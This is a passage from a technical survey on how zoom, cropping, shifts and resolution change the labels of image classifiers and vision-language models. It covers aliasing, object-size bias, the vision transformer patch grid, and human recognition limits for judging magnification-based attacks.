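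These tests shift the window without changing the magnification, so they do not measure sensitivity to zoom. Zooming a 224-pixel image by 1% is similar to a shift at the edges, where the content moves by about one pixel, but the content at the centre does not move. A zoom also has only one parameter, while a shift has two. The gap between random and worst-case zooms could be smaller or larger than the gap for shifts.

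### Best-case accuracy and the 324 zooms

For each image, Taesiri and colleagues looked for the most helpful of the 324 combinations of size and window position described earlier. The magnifications range from about 0.04 times that of the standard crop, which shrinks the photograph to a tiny patch in a black frame, to 4 times.

| Model | Standard crop | Best of 36 crops | Best of 324 crops |
|---|---|---|---|
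| AlexNet | 56.16% | 85.19% | 90.03% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.75% | 94.46% | 96.78% |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.75% | 95.05% | 97.19% |
| CLIP-ViT-L/14 | 75.03% | 94.19% | 96.78% |
| Random guessing | 0.1% | 3.6% | 32.4% |

At least 86% of the images that ResNet-50 gets wrong with the standard crop have some other framing at which it gets them right. Luck accounts for part of this, because 324 different guesses out of 1,000 classes would include the right one 32.4% of the time. The 36-crop column is better evidence. With only the 36 crops that Taesiri and colleagues picked out as mattering most, ResNet-50 reaches 94.46%, compared with 3.6% for guessing.

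Nobody can achieve a classifier's best-case accuracy in practice, because choosing the best crop requires knowing the correct label. In the snail example, the five zooms produce "snail", "isopod" and "leaf beetle", and someone who doesn't already know that the picture shows a snail has no way to tell which is right. A high best-case accuracy can even result from instability, since a classifier whose label changes with every zoom has more chances to produce the right one.

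Taesiri and colleagues suggest that newer classifiers may owe much of their accuracy to better framing, because AlexNet, from 2012, reaches 90.03% with the best crop. That would roughly match a leading 2022 classifier with one crop. But AlexNet has 324 attempts and the newer classifier has one, so the figures are consistent with the idea but support it only weakly.

Applying the same zoom to every image gives a usable accuracy. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers find hard, enlarging each image and cropping the centre raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%. Choosing the best of 324 crops for each image would give 66.68%. Even the smaller gain calls for some caution, because ImageNet-A was built from photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong, so almost any change of framing could be expected to help.

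Zooming in helped more often than zooming out across the test sets, although zooming out mattered most for drawings and sketches. The centre was the best of the nine window positions on every set. On ordinary ImageNet photographs its lead was at most about five points, compared with about 25 on ImageNet-A.

For 0.39% of the ImageNet photographs, none of the classifiers trained on ImageNet gave an acceptable label for any of the 324 crops. Some of these photographs are too dark or blurred, and others show an object in a rare form or contain a misleading shadow. Still others show several objects, but the accepted labels cover only some of them.

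Taesiri and colleagues then searched seven existing test sets for images that CLIP-ViT-L/14 mislabels at all 324 crops, and called the resulting set ImageNet-Hard. Leading classifiers with a 224-pixel input score below 19% on it. CLIP fails on these images because they were selected for its errors, but the other classifiers' low scores show that many of the images are hard for more than one model.

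### When zooming helps vision-language models

Many vision-language models can now zoom in on a picture before they answer. In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) tested current models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 601 multiple-choice questions about small details in large photographs. They sent each photograph whole, and then as an overview plus up to nine overlapping tiles. They also tried a two-step zoom, in which the model selects part of the photograph and a program crops it from the original file and sends it with the overview.

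| Model | Whole photograph | Up to nine tiles | Two-step zoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 59.2% | 73.7% | 73.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.4% | 83.5% | 81.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 58.6% | 70.5% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.1% | 80.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 38.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.7% | 83.7% | 82.2% |

Both methods can reach these accuracies in practice because, unlike choosing the best of 324 crops, neither requires knowing the correct label in advance. However, the gains for the two OpenAI models are inflated because OpenAI's service rejected 215 of the whole photographs as too large, and each rejection counted as a wrong answer. On the photographs the service accepted, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 79.0% without any zoom.

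Each model also got some questions right with the whole photograph but wrong with tiles, with totals ranging from 8 to 37 of the 601 questions. Some of these reversals may be random, since a model does not always repeat its answer when shown the same picture twice.

Zooming helps partly because the services shrink large photographs before the model receives them. A car 20 pixels wide in a drone photograph of 8,000 by 6,000 pixels reaches Claude only about 6 pixels wide. A tile cut from the original preserves more of the car's detail. But shrinking cannot be the only reason, because Claude received 304 of the photographs at full size, and tiles still improved results on those photographs by 12.2 points for Haiku and 5.3 for Sonnet.

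*What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of size from the effect of new detail. The study used 2,753 questions that three open models had answered wrongly but answered correctly when given a sharp crop of the right region. The researchers then enlarged the same region from the reduced picture the model had already received, without adding detail. Even when that picture had one-seventeenth as many pixels as the original, this corrected 47% to 73% of the failures, depending on the model and the type of question. Enlarging a random region of the same size corrected 1% to 3%.

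On questions about objects, the benefit of enlarging the existing pixels grew until the region was 6 to 12 times its original width and height. For printed text, the benefit levelled off by about 4 times, and much greater enlargement made the results worse.

Ge and colleagues supplied the correct region themselves, so their results are a best case. When the models had to locate the region in the most heavily reduced pictures, their boxes covered the target for only 19% to 62% of the questions. Even cropping to the correct region turned between 3 and 53 right answers into wrong ones in each combination of model, question set and image size.

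Zooming out tends to have the opposite effect. In *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) asked 12 models to find every copy of a small object in a picture. These models split a picture into a grid of patches called tokens, and the number of tokens across an object predicts well whether a model will find it. On a large architectural drawing, a symbol 74 pixels wide shrank to about 13 pixels, or 0.4 of a token.

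Cutting a picture into pieces without shrinking them raised the share of objects found by 0.10 to 0.46 on average when the objects were less than 1.5 tokens wide before the cut. Some software first rescales every picture so that the objects have a fixed size in pixels, which can shrink large objects. When objects shrank, the share found fell in 19 of 21 combinations of model and data, by up to 0.22. On one drawing, symbols shrank from 2.86 to 1.40 tokens wide, and GPT-5.4 found 75% of them instead of all.

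Enlarging a picture can also change the answer, even though every object keeps the same share of the frame. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested four families of models on pictures altered in 49 ways. Resampling and geometric distortion caused the largest losses, up to 34 points, and mild spatial changes often did more damage than colour or brightness changes that look much worse to a person.

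In *Can't Find Waldo*, Schild and de Melo (2026) enlarged whole pictures by 1.5 to 6 times without adding detail, and in other tests placed them on a larger white canvas. Llama-3.2-11B answered 49.9% of 1,000 questions correctly with the original pictures. It answered another 38.7% correctly with at least one of the altered versions, for a best-case accuracy of 88.6%.

The best-case figure cannot establish Schild and de Melo's conclusion that only a small fraction of wrong answers come from a basic inability to reason about the picture, because they give no baseline for guessing. On a question with four options, ten independent guesses would include the right answer 94% of the time.

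## Why classifiers depend on the size of objects

### Convolution helps with position but not with size

A convolutional network slides small filters, often 3 by 3 pixels, across a picture. At each position, each filter multiplies the pixels beneath it by its weights and adds up the results, so its output is high where the pixels match its pattern. The weights are the same everywhere, so a filter that matches a pattern in one corner also matches it in the opposite corner.

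Sharing filter weights across positions doesn't help a network recognize a pattern that changes size. For example, a one-dimensional filter with weights (−1, 2, −1) picks out thin bright lines. On a line one pixel wide (0, 1, 0), its highest output is 2, wherever the line is. If a zoom widens the line to two pixels (0, 1, 1, 0), the highest output falls to 1. A network that counts only outputs above 1.5 as a match would find the thin line anywhere in the picture but always miss the thick one.

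The network can have a second filter for thicker lines, but it has to learn that filter separately. *A novel statistical approach to analyze image classification* (2022) accordingly proposes a network with a suitable filter for each possible scale. Jansson and Lindeberg (2021), in *Scale-invariant scale-channel networks*, point out that the size of the filters and the depth of the network give it a preferred scale. They trained an ordinary convolutional network on handwritten digits and tested it on digits from half to eight times a reference size:

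| Digit sizes in training | Accuracy at sizes 0.5 to 1 | Accuracy at sizes 1 to 4 | Accuracy at sizes 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 only | 27.87% | 79.88% | 26.08% |
| 1 to 4 | 88.23% | 99.09% | 73.98% |

When the network was trained on digits of only one size, accuracy dropped sharply once the test digits differed from that size by more than a factor of about 1.4. Training on a range of sizes prevented the drop within that range but not outside it. The large digits were still legible, since another of Jansson and Lindeberg's networks, which processes each image at many scales at once, reached 96.55% accuracy on sizes 4 to 8 after training on size 2 alone.

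Photographs show objects at many sizes, so a network trained on ImageNet can learn some tolerance to changes in size. Longon (2025), in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, found signs of this in a small ResNet. The network's layers are grouped into blocks, and each block adds its input to the result of its own processing. Each filter's output is called a channel. In some channels, the input responds to a small version of a pattern and the block's processing responds to a larger version, so the sum responds to both. About 18% of the channels in two of the blocks met Longon's criteria for this behavior. Disabling them reduced accuracy on magnified images disproportionately compared with disabling random channels. The effect was small, and Longon identified the channels using synthetic images, so this is tentative evidence of partial tolerance. Singh and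 Davis (2017), in *An Analysis of Scale Invariance in Object Detection*, tested networks on small ImageNet objects and concluded that the networks are not robust to changes in scale.

### One-pixel changes

Limited tolerance of size would explain why a large zoom causes errors. It doesn't explain why a label should change when an object grows by 1%, as Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, found that it often does. They took 1,000 random ImageNet images and made two nearly identical pictures from each, using four methods:

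- Crop a random square from the image and resize it to the network's input size. For the second picture, shift the square diagonally by one pixel before cropping.
- Shrink the image until its shorter side measures 100 pixels and place it on a black canvas of 224 by 224 pixels. For the second picture, move it by one pixel.
- Do the same, but fill the black area with a blurry continuation of the image.
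- Place the shrunken image on the black canvas and, for the second picture, enlarge it by one pixel without moving it, for example from 100 to 101 pixels.

The last method is a zoom of m = 1.01 in which nothing leaves the frame. With all four methods, a person can't see the difference between the original picture and the changed one.

Azulay and Weiss tested six networks. For VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, the one-pixel shift of the crop changed the label for 5% to 14% of the images, and the shift on the black canvas changed it for 11% to 29%. Training or preparation details seem to matter as well as architecture, because two versions of ResNet50 from different software packages had rates of 6% and 14% in the crop test.

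These figures come from a single fixed change to each image, so they are not worst-case rates. They also count every change of label, including changes from one wrong label to another.

Azulay and Weiss then varied the size of the image on the canvas. When it nearly filled the canvas, at about 220 pixels, shifting or enlarging it by one pixel changed the label about 10% of the time. At about 100 pixels, the rate rose to about 30% for the more modern networks. They propose one cause in the architecture and one in the training images.

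### Aliasing inside the network

To save computation, most convolutional networks discard some of their intermediate results. A layer with a stride of 2, for instance, keeps only every second output in each direction. Mouton, Myburgh and Davel (2021), in *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs*, illustrate the effect with a filter of weights (1, 0, 1) and a row of ten pixels that are all 0 except for a neighbouring 1 and 2:

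| Position of the 1 and 2 | All outputs | Every second output | Sum of the kept outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 2, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 2 |
| One pixel to the right | 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 2, 2 | 4 |
| Two pixels to the right | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2 |

The full set of outputs always adds up to 6, but the sum of the kept outputs doubles when the pattern moves one pixel and returns to its original value when the pattern moves two. The sums matter because many networks, including ResNet50, average each filter's outputs over the whole picture before choosing a label.

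This is aliasing, which can also occur when a program shrinks a photograph. By the sampling theorem, samples preserve a signal only if the sampling rate is at least twice the signal's highest frequency. A filter that responds strongly at one pixel and not at all at the next produces very high frequencies, so keeping only every second output samples the signal too coarsely. The strides of successive layers multiply, reaching a factor of 60 in InceptionResNetV2, so Azulay and Weiss expect that network to be exactly invariant to only one in 60², or 3,600, possible shifts.

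A 1% zoom moves the edges of the picture by about a pixel but leaves the centre in place, so some parts of an object may line up with the outputs the network keeps while others no longer do. The averages can then change even though the object is almost the same size.

The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur before sampling. Azulay and Weiss show that blurring works for a purely linear system but can fail in a neural network, because a network also contains nonlinear steps such as the ReLU, which sets low values to zero. Their example uses two signals that differ by a one-pixel shift:

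| | At the start | After blurring | Every second value kept | Values below 5 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First signal | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0 | 0, 4, 4, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Second signal | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 6, 1, 0 | 0, 6, 0, 0 |
| Sums | 1 and 1 | 16 and 16 | 8 and 8 | 0 and 6 |

After blurring and sampling, both signals still sum to 8. The threshold then removes everything from the first signal but leaves the 6 in the second. (An ordinary ReLU with a threshold of 5 would also subtract 5 from the surviving value, so the sums would still differ, at 0 and 1.) Whether blurring helps therefore depends on the network's learned weights and thresholds.

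Two further experiments support aliasing as a cause. Azulay and Weiss trained classifiers on the outputs of intermediate layers and found that a one-pixel shift changed the label less than 5% of the time in early layers, but more often in deeper ones, after more subsampling. They also trained a network without subsampling on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. It was about 80% accurate, similar to a comparable network with subsampling, and its output was perfectly invariant to shifts. However, this experiment tested changes in position, and removing subsampling would not make a filter match a larger pattern.

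Subsampling can also help because, as Mouton and colleagues note, it shrinks movements. A shift of four pixels becomes a shift of one after subsampling by four. They measured how similar a network's outputs were before and after shifts of up to ten pixels on CIFAR-10, where 1 is the highest similarity. Without subsampling, the similarity was about 0.6. With subsampling by a factor of eight, it was 0.61 if the network pooled (merged) outputs over 2 by 2 windows, and 0.79 with 5 by 5 windows. Subsampling thus helped when enough pooling had first made neighbouring values similar.

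### Photographers' bias

Networks normally train on random crops, which show the same object at many positions and sizes. According to Azulay and Weiss, this teaches them to give the same label after a small shift or zoom only for images like those in the training set, because training rewards this on those images alone.

The sizes and positions of objects in ImageNet are far from random. Azulay and Weiss marked the dogs' eyes in its photographs of Tibetan terriers and found that almost all the pictures were centred close-ups of the face. They call this photographers' bias. A network can label these photographs correctly without learning to recognise a terrier that is small and far from the centre.

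To test the idea, they measured how typical each test image was by comparing it with the ten most similar training images, using the features that ResNet50 computes just before its final layer. A one-pixel shift of the crop almost never changed the label of the most typical images, but it changed the label of the least typical ones nearly 30% of the time. Black borders can't explain this result, because the crop method doesn't add any. The pattern was similar in all three networks they compared.

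Another possible explanation is that the two highest scores are close together on unusual images, where classifiers are usually less certain, so even a slight disturbance can reverse their order. The network could then be equally sensitive to shifts on every image, with the label changing only where the gap between the scores is small. Azulay and Weiss found that one network's confidence predicted how stable the other networks were, but less well than typicality did. This favours their explanation, though typicality may simply be a better measure of the networks' uncertainty.

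### Training crops and test crops

Standard image preparation also introduces a bias: Touvron and colleagues found that objects usually look larger during training than during testing. In training, the program picks a random crop covering between 8% and 100% of the photograph and resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels. In testing, it uses the central 224 by 224 pixels of a photograph resized to 256. *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition* (2020) calculates that the average training crop covers 54% of the photograph's area. The test crop covers 77% of a square photograph.

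Consider an object 100 pixels wide in a photograph of 500 by 500. In testing, its width is always 100 × 256/500, or 51 pixels. In training, it depends on the crop:

| Share of the photograph in the training crop | Side of the crop | Width of the object after resizing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 500 pixels | 45 pixels |
| 25% | 250 pixels | 90 pixels |
| 8% | 141 pixels | 158 pixels |

If σ is the side of the training crop as a fraction of the photograph's side, the ratio of the two sizes is:

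size in testing / size in training = σ × 256/224

The average of σ is about 0.71, which gives a ratio of about 0.8. The object is larger in training than in testing for the roughly three quarters of crops with σ below 0.875.

To undo a ratio of 0.8, the test image has to be magnified by 1/0.8 = 1.25. Touvron and colleagues avoided doing this with a tighter crop, which would have removed part of the scene. They fed the network a larger picture with the same framing instead. A ResNet-50 trained on inputs of 224 pixels had the following accuracy:

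| Width of the test input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 64 pixels | 29.4% |
| 128 pixels | 65.4% |
| 224 pixels | 77.0% |
| 256 pixels | 78.0% |
| 288 pixels | 78.4% |
| 320 pixels | 78.3% |
| 384 pixels | 77.7% |
| 448 pixels | 76.6% |

Accuracy is highest at 288 pixels, where objects are 1.29 times their usual size, close to the predicted 1.25. A larger picture also contains more detail, which could raise accuracy on its own. To test this, Touvron and colleagues trained another network on randomly placed crops of a fixed size, so that training no longer magnified the objects. Its accuracy rose only from 74.6% at 224 pixels to 75.2% at 256, and fell to 71.7% at 384, where the original network was still more accurate than at 224. Most of the benefit of larger test pictures therefore came from matching the object sizes in training.

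Another ResNet-50 in the same study, trained at 128 pixels, reaches 73.3% accuracy on 128-pixel pictures. The network trained at 224 pixels reaches only 65.4% on them, 11.6 points below its usual accuracy. Missing detail explains perhaps 4 of those points, since the network trained on small pictures scores about 4 points below the 224-pixel network's usual accuracy. The other 8 come from the change in resolution between training and testing. Object size may not account for all 8, because a smaller input also changes the statistics of the network's final averages, which cover fewer positions.

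### What each cause predicts

A zoom can therefore change a label through aliasing, through an unfamiliar object size or by removing something useful from the frame. Each of these should leave a different pattern of errors:

| Cause | Very small zooms | Large zooms | Whole picture stays in the frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aliasing | Jagged changes, with labels that can switch back | No steady trend | Errors still occur |
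| Unfamiliar object size | Little effect | Steady decline away from the familiar sizes | Errors still occur |
| Loss of context or object parts | Little effect until something useful leaves the frame | Growing losses as more disappears | No errors |

Enlarging an image from 100 to 101 pixels on a black canvas crops nothing out and barely changes the object's size, so aliasing is the best explanation for the label changes in that test. Aliasing is also consistent with the way the snail's label alternates as the crop tightens. It seems to do more harm when the object is an unfamiliar size, since one-pixel changes had about three times as much effect at 100 pixels as at 220.

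Touvron and colleagues also found that accuracy changed unevenly when they increased the input size of a ResNet-50 one pixel at a time. It dropped at multiples of 32, including a large drop just after 256. They attribute this to strides that don't fit the image exactly, so the network ignores part of the margin. This too comes from sampling on a grid, but it is a border effect, not the aliasing that Azulay and Weiss describe.

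*ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (Vishniakov, Shen and Liu, 2023) measured the accuracy of convolutional networks (ConvNeXt) and vision transformers (ViT) at zooms up to m = 3. Some of the models were trained on labelled images and others on captioned images, as CLIP was. Accuracy fell steadily as the zoom increased. The medium-sized ConvNeXt trained on labels scored 85.5% without a zoom, 84.5% at m = 1.25, 82.7% at 1.5, 78.3% at 2 and 68.5% at 3.

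That looks like the decline expected from unfamiliar size, but a crop also removes more of the scene at each step. In a separate test, Vishniakov and colleagues changed the size of the whole input. An input of 336 pixels makes objects as large in pixels as a 1.5× crop does, and one of 640 pixels makes them almost as large as a 3× crop does. The two tests together help separate size from lost content:

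| Model | No zoom | 1.5× crop | Whole picture, 1.5× | 3× crop | Whole picture, 2.9× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, labels | 85.5% | 82.7% | 85.8% | 68.5% | 81.5% |
| ViT, labels | 85.5% | 79.7% | 84.2% | 54.8% | 74.5% |
| ConvNeXt, captions | 66.3% | 60.0% | 59.7% | 33.3% | 18.9% |
| ViT, captions | 67.0% | 61.3% | 65.4% | 36.1% | 51.9% |

For three of the four models, most of the loss disappears when the whole picture stays in view, so the content removed by cropping must account for much of their decline. The ConvNeXt trained on labels loses 17 points with a 3× crop, but only 4 when the whole picture is enlarged nearly as much. The ConvNeXt trained on captions, however, does worse with the enlarged whole picture than with the crop. The comparison is imperfect because a larger input also gives the network more positions to combine, which can disturb its final layers.

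Loss of content could also explain why a 1.25× crop slightly lowered accuracy in all of these models, even though it brings objects closer to their average size in standard training. The crop removes 36% of the picture. An average-sized object in the centre would still be complete, so the lost content would be mainly background, or parts of large or off-centre objects.

Jansson and Lindeberg observed the effect of partial views more directly. One of their networks processed enlarged copies of a picture through a window of fixed size, which often covered only part of a large digit. After training on size 2, this network was 97.96% accurate at sizes 1 to 4 but only 69.28% accurate at sizes 4 to 8, compared with 96.55% for the network that kept the whole digit in view. They believe that unfamiliar fragments of digits produced misleadingly high scores.

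The errors caused by zooming out probably come from unfamiliar object size and lost detail, because zooming out removes nothing from the scene. The comparison between ResNets trained at 128 and 224 pixels suggests that unfamiliar size often matters more. Vishniakov and colleagues also found that all four of their main models made more errors than usual on photographs that human annotators had marked as showing a smaller object.

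### Vision transformers

A basic vision transformer still samples the image on a grid, though it uses patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, instead of sliding 3 by 3 filters. It turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) explains that this is mathematically the same as a convolution with 16 by 16 filters and a stride of 16. A shift of one pixel changes the contents of every patch. Only shifts by a multiple of 16 pixels in both directions, which make up one in 256 whole-pixel shifts, move whole patches along the grid unchanged.

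Even then, the network may not treat the patches identically, because it usually adds a code for each patch's position. *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (2023) identifies the patches and position codes as the parts of a basic transformer that don't respond predictably to shifts. *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant* (2023) notes that some later designs group tokens into fixed windows, so a shift that isn't a multiple of the window size changes which tokens the network processes together.

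The two sources differ from Michaeli and Soudry on attention, the step in which a transformer relates the tokens to one another. *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* treats attention across the whole picture as safe, while Michaeli and Soudry consider standard attention a further problem. Both can be right, because attention handles tokens the same way when only their positions change, but a shift by part of a patch changes the tokens themselves, and the nonlinear step inside attention can then distort the result.

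Michaeli and Soudry tested XCiT, a transformer with some convolutional layers, on shifts of up to six pixels in which pixels pushed off one side of the image reappear on the other. Choosing the worst of these 169 shifts for each image reduced XCiT's accuracy from 82.0% to 70.9%. The accuracy of a version redesigned to prevent aliasing fell only from 81.8% to 81.3%. Since these shifts remove nothing from the image, the experiment is strong evidence that sampling causes most of this model's sensitivity to them.

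Shifman and Weiss found that the probability DINOv2 gives the correct class rises and falls repeatedly as the crop moves sideways, which they attribute to the transformer's non-overlapping patches. Vishniakov and colleagues, by contrast, describe all their models as robust to shifts because average accuracy hardly changed. The two findings are compatible, since average accuracy can stay about the same when some labels become wrong and others become right.

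Vishniakov and colleagues compared seven pairs of transformers and convolutional networks of similar size and training. At 3× zoom, the transformer had lower accuracy in six of the pairs. The exception was the medium-sized pair trained on captions, so the weakness doesn't come from the patch grid alone.

It is less clear how transformers respond to very small zooms, which move most of the content by only a fraction of a pixel. Michaeli and Soudry found that a plain ViT lost more accuracy than the other transformers they tested when the crop moved by whole pixels, but did better than the ordinary hybrid designs when the picture moved by fractions of a pixel. Its coarse grid may therefore be less of a handicap under a 1% zoom than the whole-pixel results suggest. The smallest zoom Vishniakov and colleagues tried was 1.25×, too large a step to reveal jagged changes. Repeating Azulay and Weiss's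 change from 100 to 101 pixels on a plain ViT would test this directly.

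## How far an image may be magnified before the object is unrecognisable

Vishniakov and colleagues found that accuracy falls steadily as a crop tightens to 3×, but some of those errors may occur because the crop no longer shows enough to identify the object. A photograph of a dog, magnified far enough, shows only fur, and no person could name the animal either. Any attack, test or proof therefore needs a maximum magnification. The threshold problem is how to set that maximum so that the original label is still correct.

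### Four different limits

Take an image x that shows one object, with the correct label y. (With several objects, a zoom can also change which of them the label should describe.) Let h(x, m) be the share of people who name the object correctly when they see only the picture at magnification m, and let τ be the lowest share that counts as recognition. The human limit for that image is:

M(x) = the largest M such that h(x, m) ≥ τ for every m from 1 to M

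A wrong label counts as the classifier's error if m is no greater than M(x). It is easy to confuse the human limit with three others:

- The device limit is the highest magnification that the lens or the software can produce.
- The model limit is the lowest magnification at which the classifier gives a wrong label. Kirupakaran's characteristic scale is a similar limit for shrunken images, averaged over a whole test set.
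- The frame limit is the magnification at which part of the object starts to leave the picture.

Suppose a lens magnifies up to 5.4×, the object starts to leave the frame at 1.24×, and people can recognise it up to 3×. A classifier that first fails at 1.4× has made an error, because people can still recognise the object with a strip of it missing. If the classifier first fails at 3.5×, the failure is still within the lens's range, but people can't recognise the object either.

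Only the human limit can justify calling the classifier wrong. The device limit describes the equipment. The model limit can't be the standard, because finding it requires already knowing which labels are wrong. The frame limit is geometric, and people recognise many objects when they see only a part.

The human limit depends on how precise the label is. Many people could not identify a Tibetan terrier from among 120 dog breeds even in the original photograph, so h(x, 1) may already be below τ. A tester can instead measure how far people's success rate falls from its value at m = 1, or use a broader label such as "dog" for both people and the classifier.

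People judging whether the object is recognisable also need to see the same pixels as the classifier. This matters most when zooming out, because the object may become too small to make out. In the stop sign test, the sign was probably about 11 pixels wide in the classifier's input at 0.5× from 9 metres. Someone looking at the full photograph on a phone would see far more detail.

### When the object leaves the frame

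A frame 224 pixels wide extends 112 pixels from its centre in each direction. Suppose an object reaches 40 pixels to the left of the centre, 90 to the right, and 70 both up and down. Zooming multiplies these distances by m, so the right side of the object meets the edge when 90m = 112, at m = 1.24. The top and bottom follow at 112/70 = 1.6, and the left side at 112/40 = 2.8. In general:

frame limit = 112 / (greatest distance from the centre of the frame to a side of the object)

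At magnification m, the frame covers 112/m pixels of the original picture in each direction from its centre. At m = 2 that is 56 pixels, which includes all 40 pixels of the object on the left, 56 of the 90 on the right, and 56 of the 70 both above and below. The visible part of the object's bounding box, the smallest upright rectangle around it, measures 96 by 112 pixels. The full box measures 130 by 140, so 10,752 / 18,200, or 59%, of its area remains.

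The same calculation for a small and a large object in the centre of the frame gives very different results:

| Magnification | Small object, 40 × 40 | Off-centre object, 130 × 140 | Large object, 200 × 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.24 | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| 1.5 | 100% | 88% | 56% |
| 2 | 100% | 59% | 31% |
| 3 | 100% | 31% | 14% |
| 5.4 | 100% | 9% | 4% |

A single limit for all images therefore affects them unequally. At m = 2, the small object is still complete and is easier to see, while more than two thirds of the large one is cropped out. Position also matters, since the off-centre object's whole height would fit in the frame up to m = 1.6 if the zoom were centred on it.

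The visible share of the box is only a rough guide to recognition. Most people could name an eagle from the part of its box that contains the head, but perhaps not from an equal area of feathers. The visible share also does not measure blur. Zooming into a finished 224-pixel image by 5.4× leaves about 41 original pixels across the frame. *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch* (Fonaryov and Lindenbaum, 2020) cites earlier research in which people recognised colour images of 32 by 32 pixels well. At these magnifications, missing parts therefore probably hinder people more than blur does.

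### The limits in the zoom-attack papers

In *Adversarial Zoom Lens*, Hu and Shi describe ω as the threshold of the magnification but give neither a value nor a reason for choosing one. For the camera, they state that the zoom factor T generally runs from 0.5 to 5.4 in steps of 0.1, but they do not relate these 50 settings to what people can recognise. The range also does not match the phone they name, an iPhone 6s, which has a single rear lens and no setting below 1×.

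The upper limit of 5.4× can be harmless or severe, depending on how much of the image the object fills at 1×. A stop sign 6 metres away would span about 32 of the 224 pixels at 1× and about 170 at 5.4×, so it would still fit if centred. Russakovsky and colleagues' average ImageNet object, if square and centred, would have only about 10% of its area left in the frame at 5.4×.

Hu and Shi write that people can still identify a magnified jellyfish, bubble and bee, and that an enlarged image keeps its meaning even if only part of the object is visible. In their companion paper on scaled images, they say the larger zooms obviously show only part of the object, and again describe the meaning as unchanged. For the outdoor photographs, they add that people tend to ignore the background and see a street sign. Neither paper reports a test in which people labelled the zoomed pictures.

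The claim is still plausible for the mild zooms in ImageNet-CS. The largest crop magnifies a 500 by 375 photograph by no more than 1.19 times, so it cuts into an object only if the object reaches at least 84% of the way from the centre to an edge. An average-sized object in the centre stays complete.

The attack's 33.7% success rate on ResNet50 is harder to judge because it depends on ω. The largest N that Hu and Shi mention for a successful example is 54. If ω was close to that, most of the successful zooms probably left the object recognisable. But the paper gives no rule for limiting ω, so another researcher could choose a larger value and report a higher rate. With no limit, the rate would approach 100% on any classifier, because enough magnification turns any photograph into a featureless patch.

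### Minimal recognisable crops

Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016), in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, measured how little of an object people need to see to recognise it. They began with a picture of the whole object. Whenever at least half of the participants could name the object in a picture, the researchers tested slightly reduced versions of that picture, either crops 20% smaller or the same image at 20% lower resolution. The search ended at a minimal recognisable crop, which at least half of the participants could name although fewer than half could name any of its reduced versions.

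Recognition fell by an average of 71 percentage points at this last step. This figure somewhat overstates the typical drop because it compares each minimal crop with its least-recognised reduced version.

Ben-Yosef, Assif and Ullman (2017), in *Structured learning and detailed interpretation of minimal object images*, looked for the features that people lost at that step, such as a short piece of outline or the point where two outlines meet. People could identify about eight parts in a typical minimal crop, so the crop contained little redundant detail. In some tests, recolouring four or fewer pixels to match their neighbours removed a feature that people relied on.

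Shortening a crop's sides by 20% and enlarging the result to the original size gives a digital zoom of 1/0.8 = 1.25×. If recognition falls from 90% to 20% in one such step, any threshold τ between those values puts the human limit within that step, so the exact choice of τ matters less. But the sharp drop occurs along one particular sequence of crops. An object has many minimal crops in different places, and a zoom into the centre of the picture may never reach any of them.

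*What Takes the Brain so Long* (Benoni, Harari and Ullman, 2020) reports an average minimal crop of 15 pixels across in its own experiment, compared with 50 for the picture of the whole object. That is 9% of the area, about the same as the share of the off-centre object that remains at 5.4×. At 2×, where 59% remains, people would very likely still recognise that object, but at 5.4× it would depend on which part was left. The comparison is rough because lower resolution accounts for some of the reduction from 50 pixels to 15, and the pictures were grey and coarse to begin with.

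Benoni and colleagues also showed that the human limit depends on viewing time. They tested 445 students on objects from ten categories, either with unlimited time or with a brief view. After some of the brief views, a scrambled picture, called a mask, interrupted further processing:

| Picture | 200 milliseconds, then a mask | Unlimited time |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal crop | 18% | 69% |
| Slightly larger crop | 34% | 93% |
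| Whole object | 99% | 100% |

With τ = 50%, the slightly larger crop is beyond the human limit after a glance but well within it when people have unlimited time. Unlimited time is better for deciding whether a label is still correct, because that depends on whether the picture contains enough information. A brief view is better for comparing a classifier with, for example, a driver who glances at a sign.

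Benoni and colleagues marked answers leniently in this experiment, accepting "bee" for a fly, "wheel" for a bicycle and "tie" for a suit. Such answers would normally be wrong on an ImageNet test, so people would reach their limit at a lower magnification if they had to give the exact label.

### Crops that split networks but not people

Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019), in *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for similar sharp drops in three ImageNet networks. They define a fragile recognition image as a region of a picture for which a slight change in size or position greatly changes the network's output. In practice, they counted a region as fragile if the change turned a correct answer into a wrong one or a wrong answer into a correct one. An answer was correct if the right class was among the network's top five predictions.

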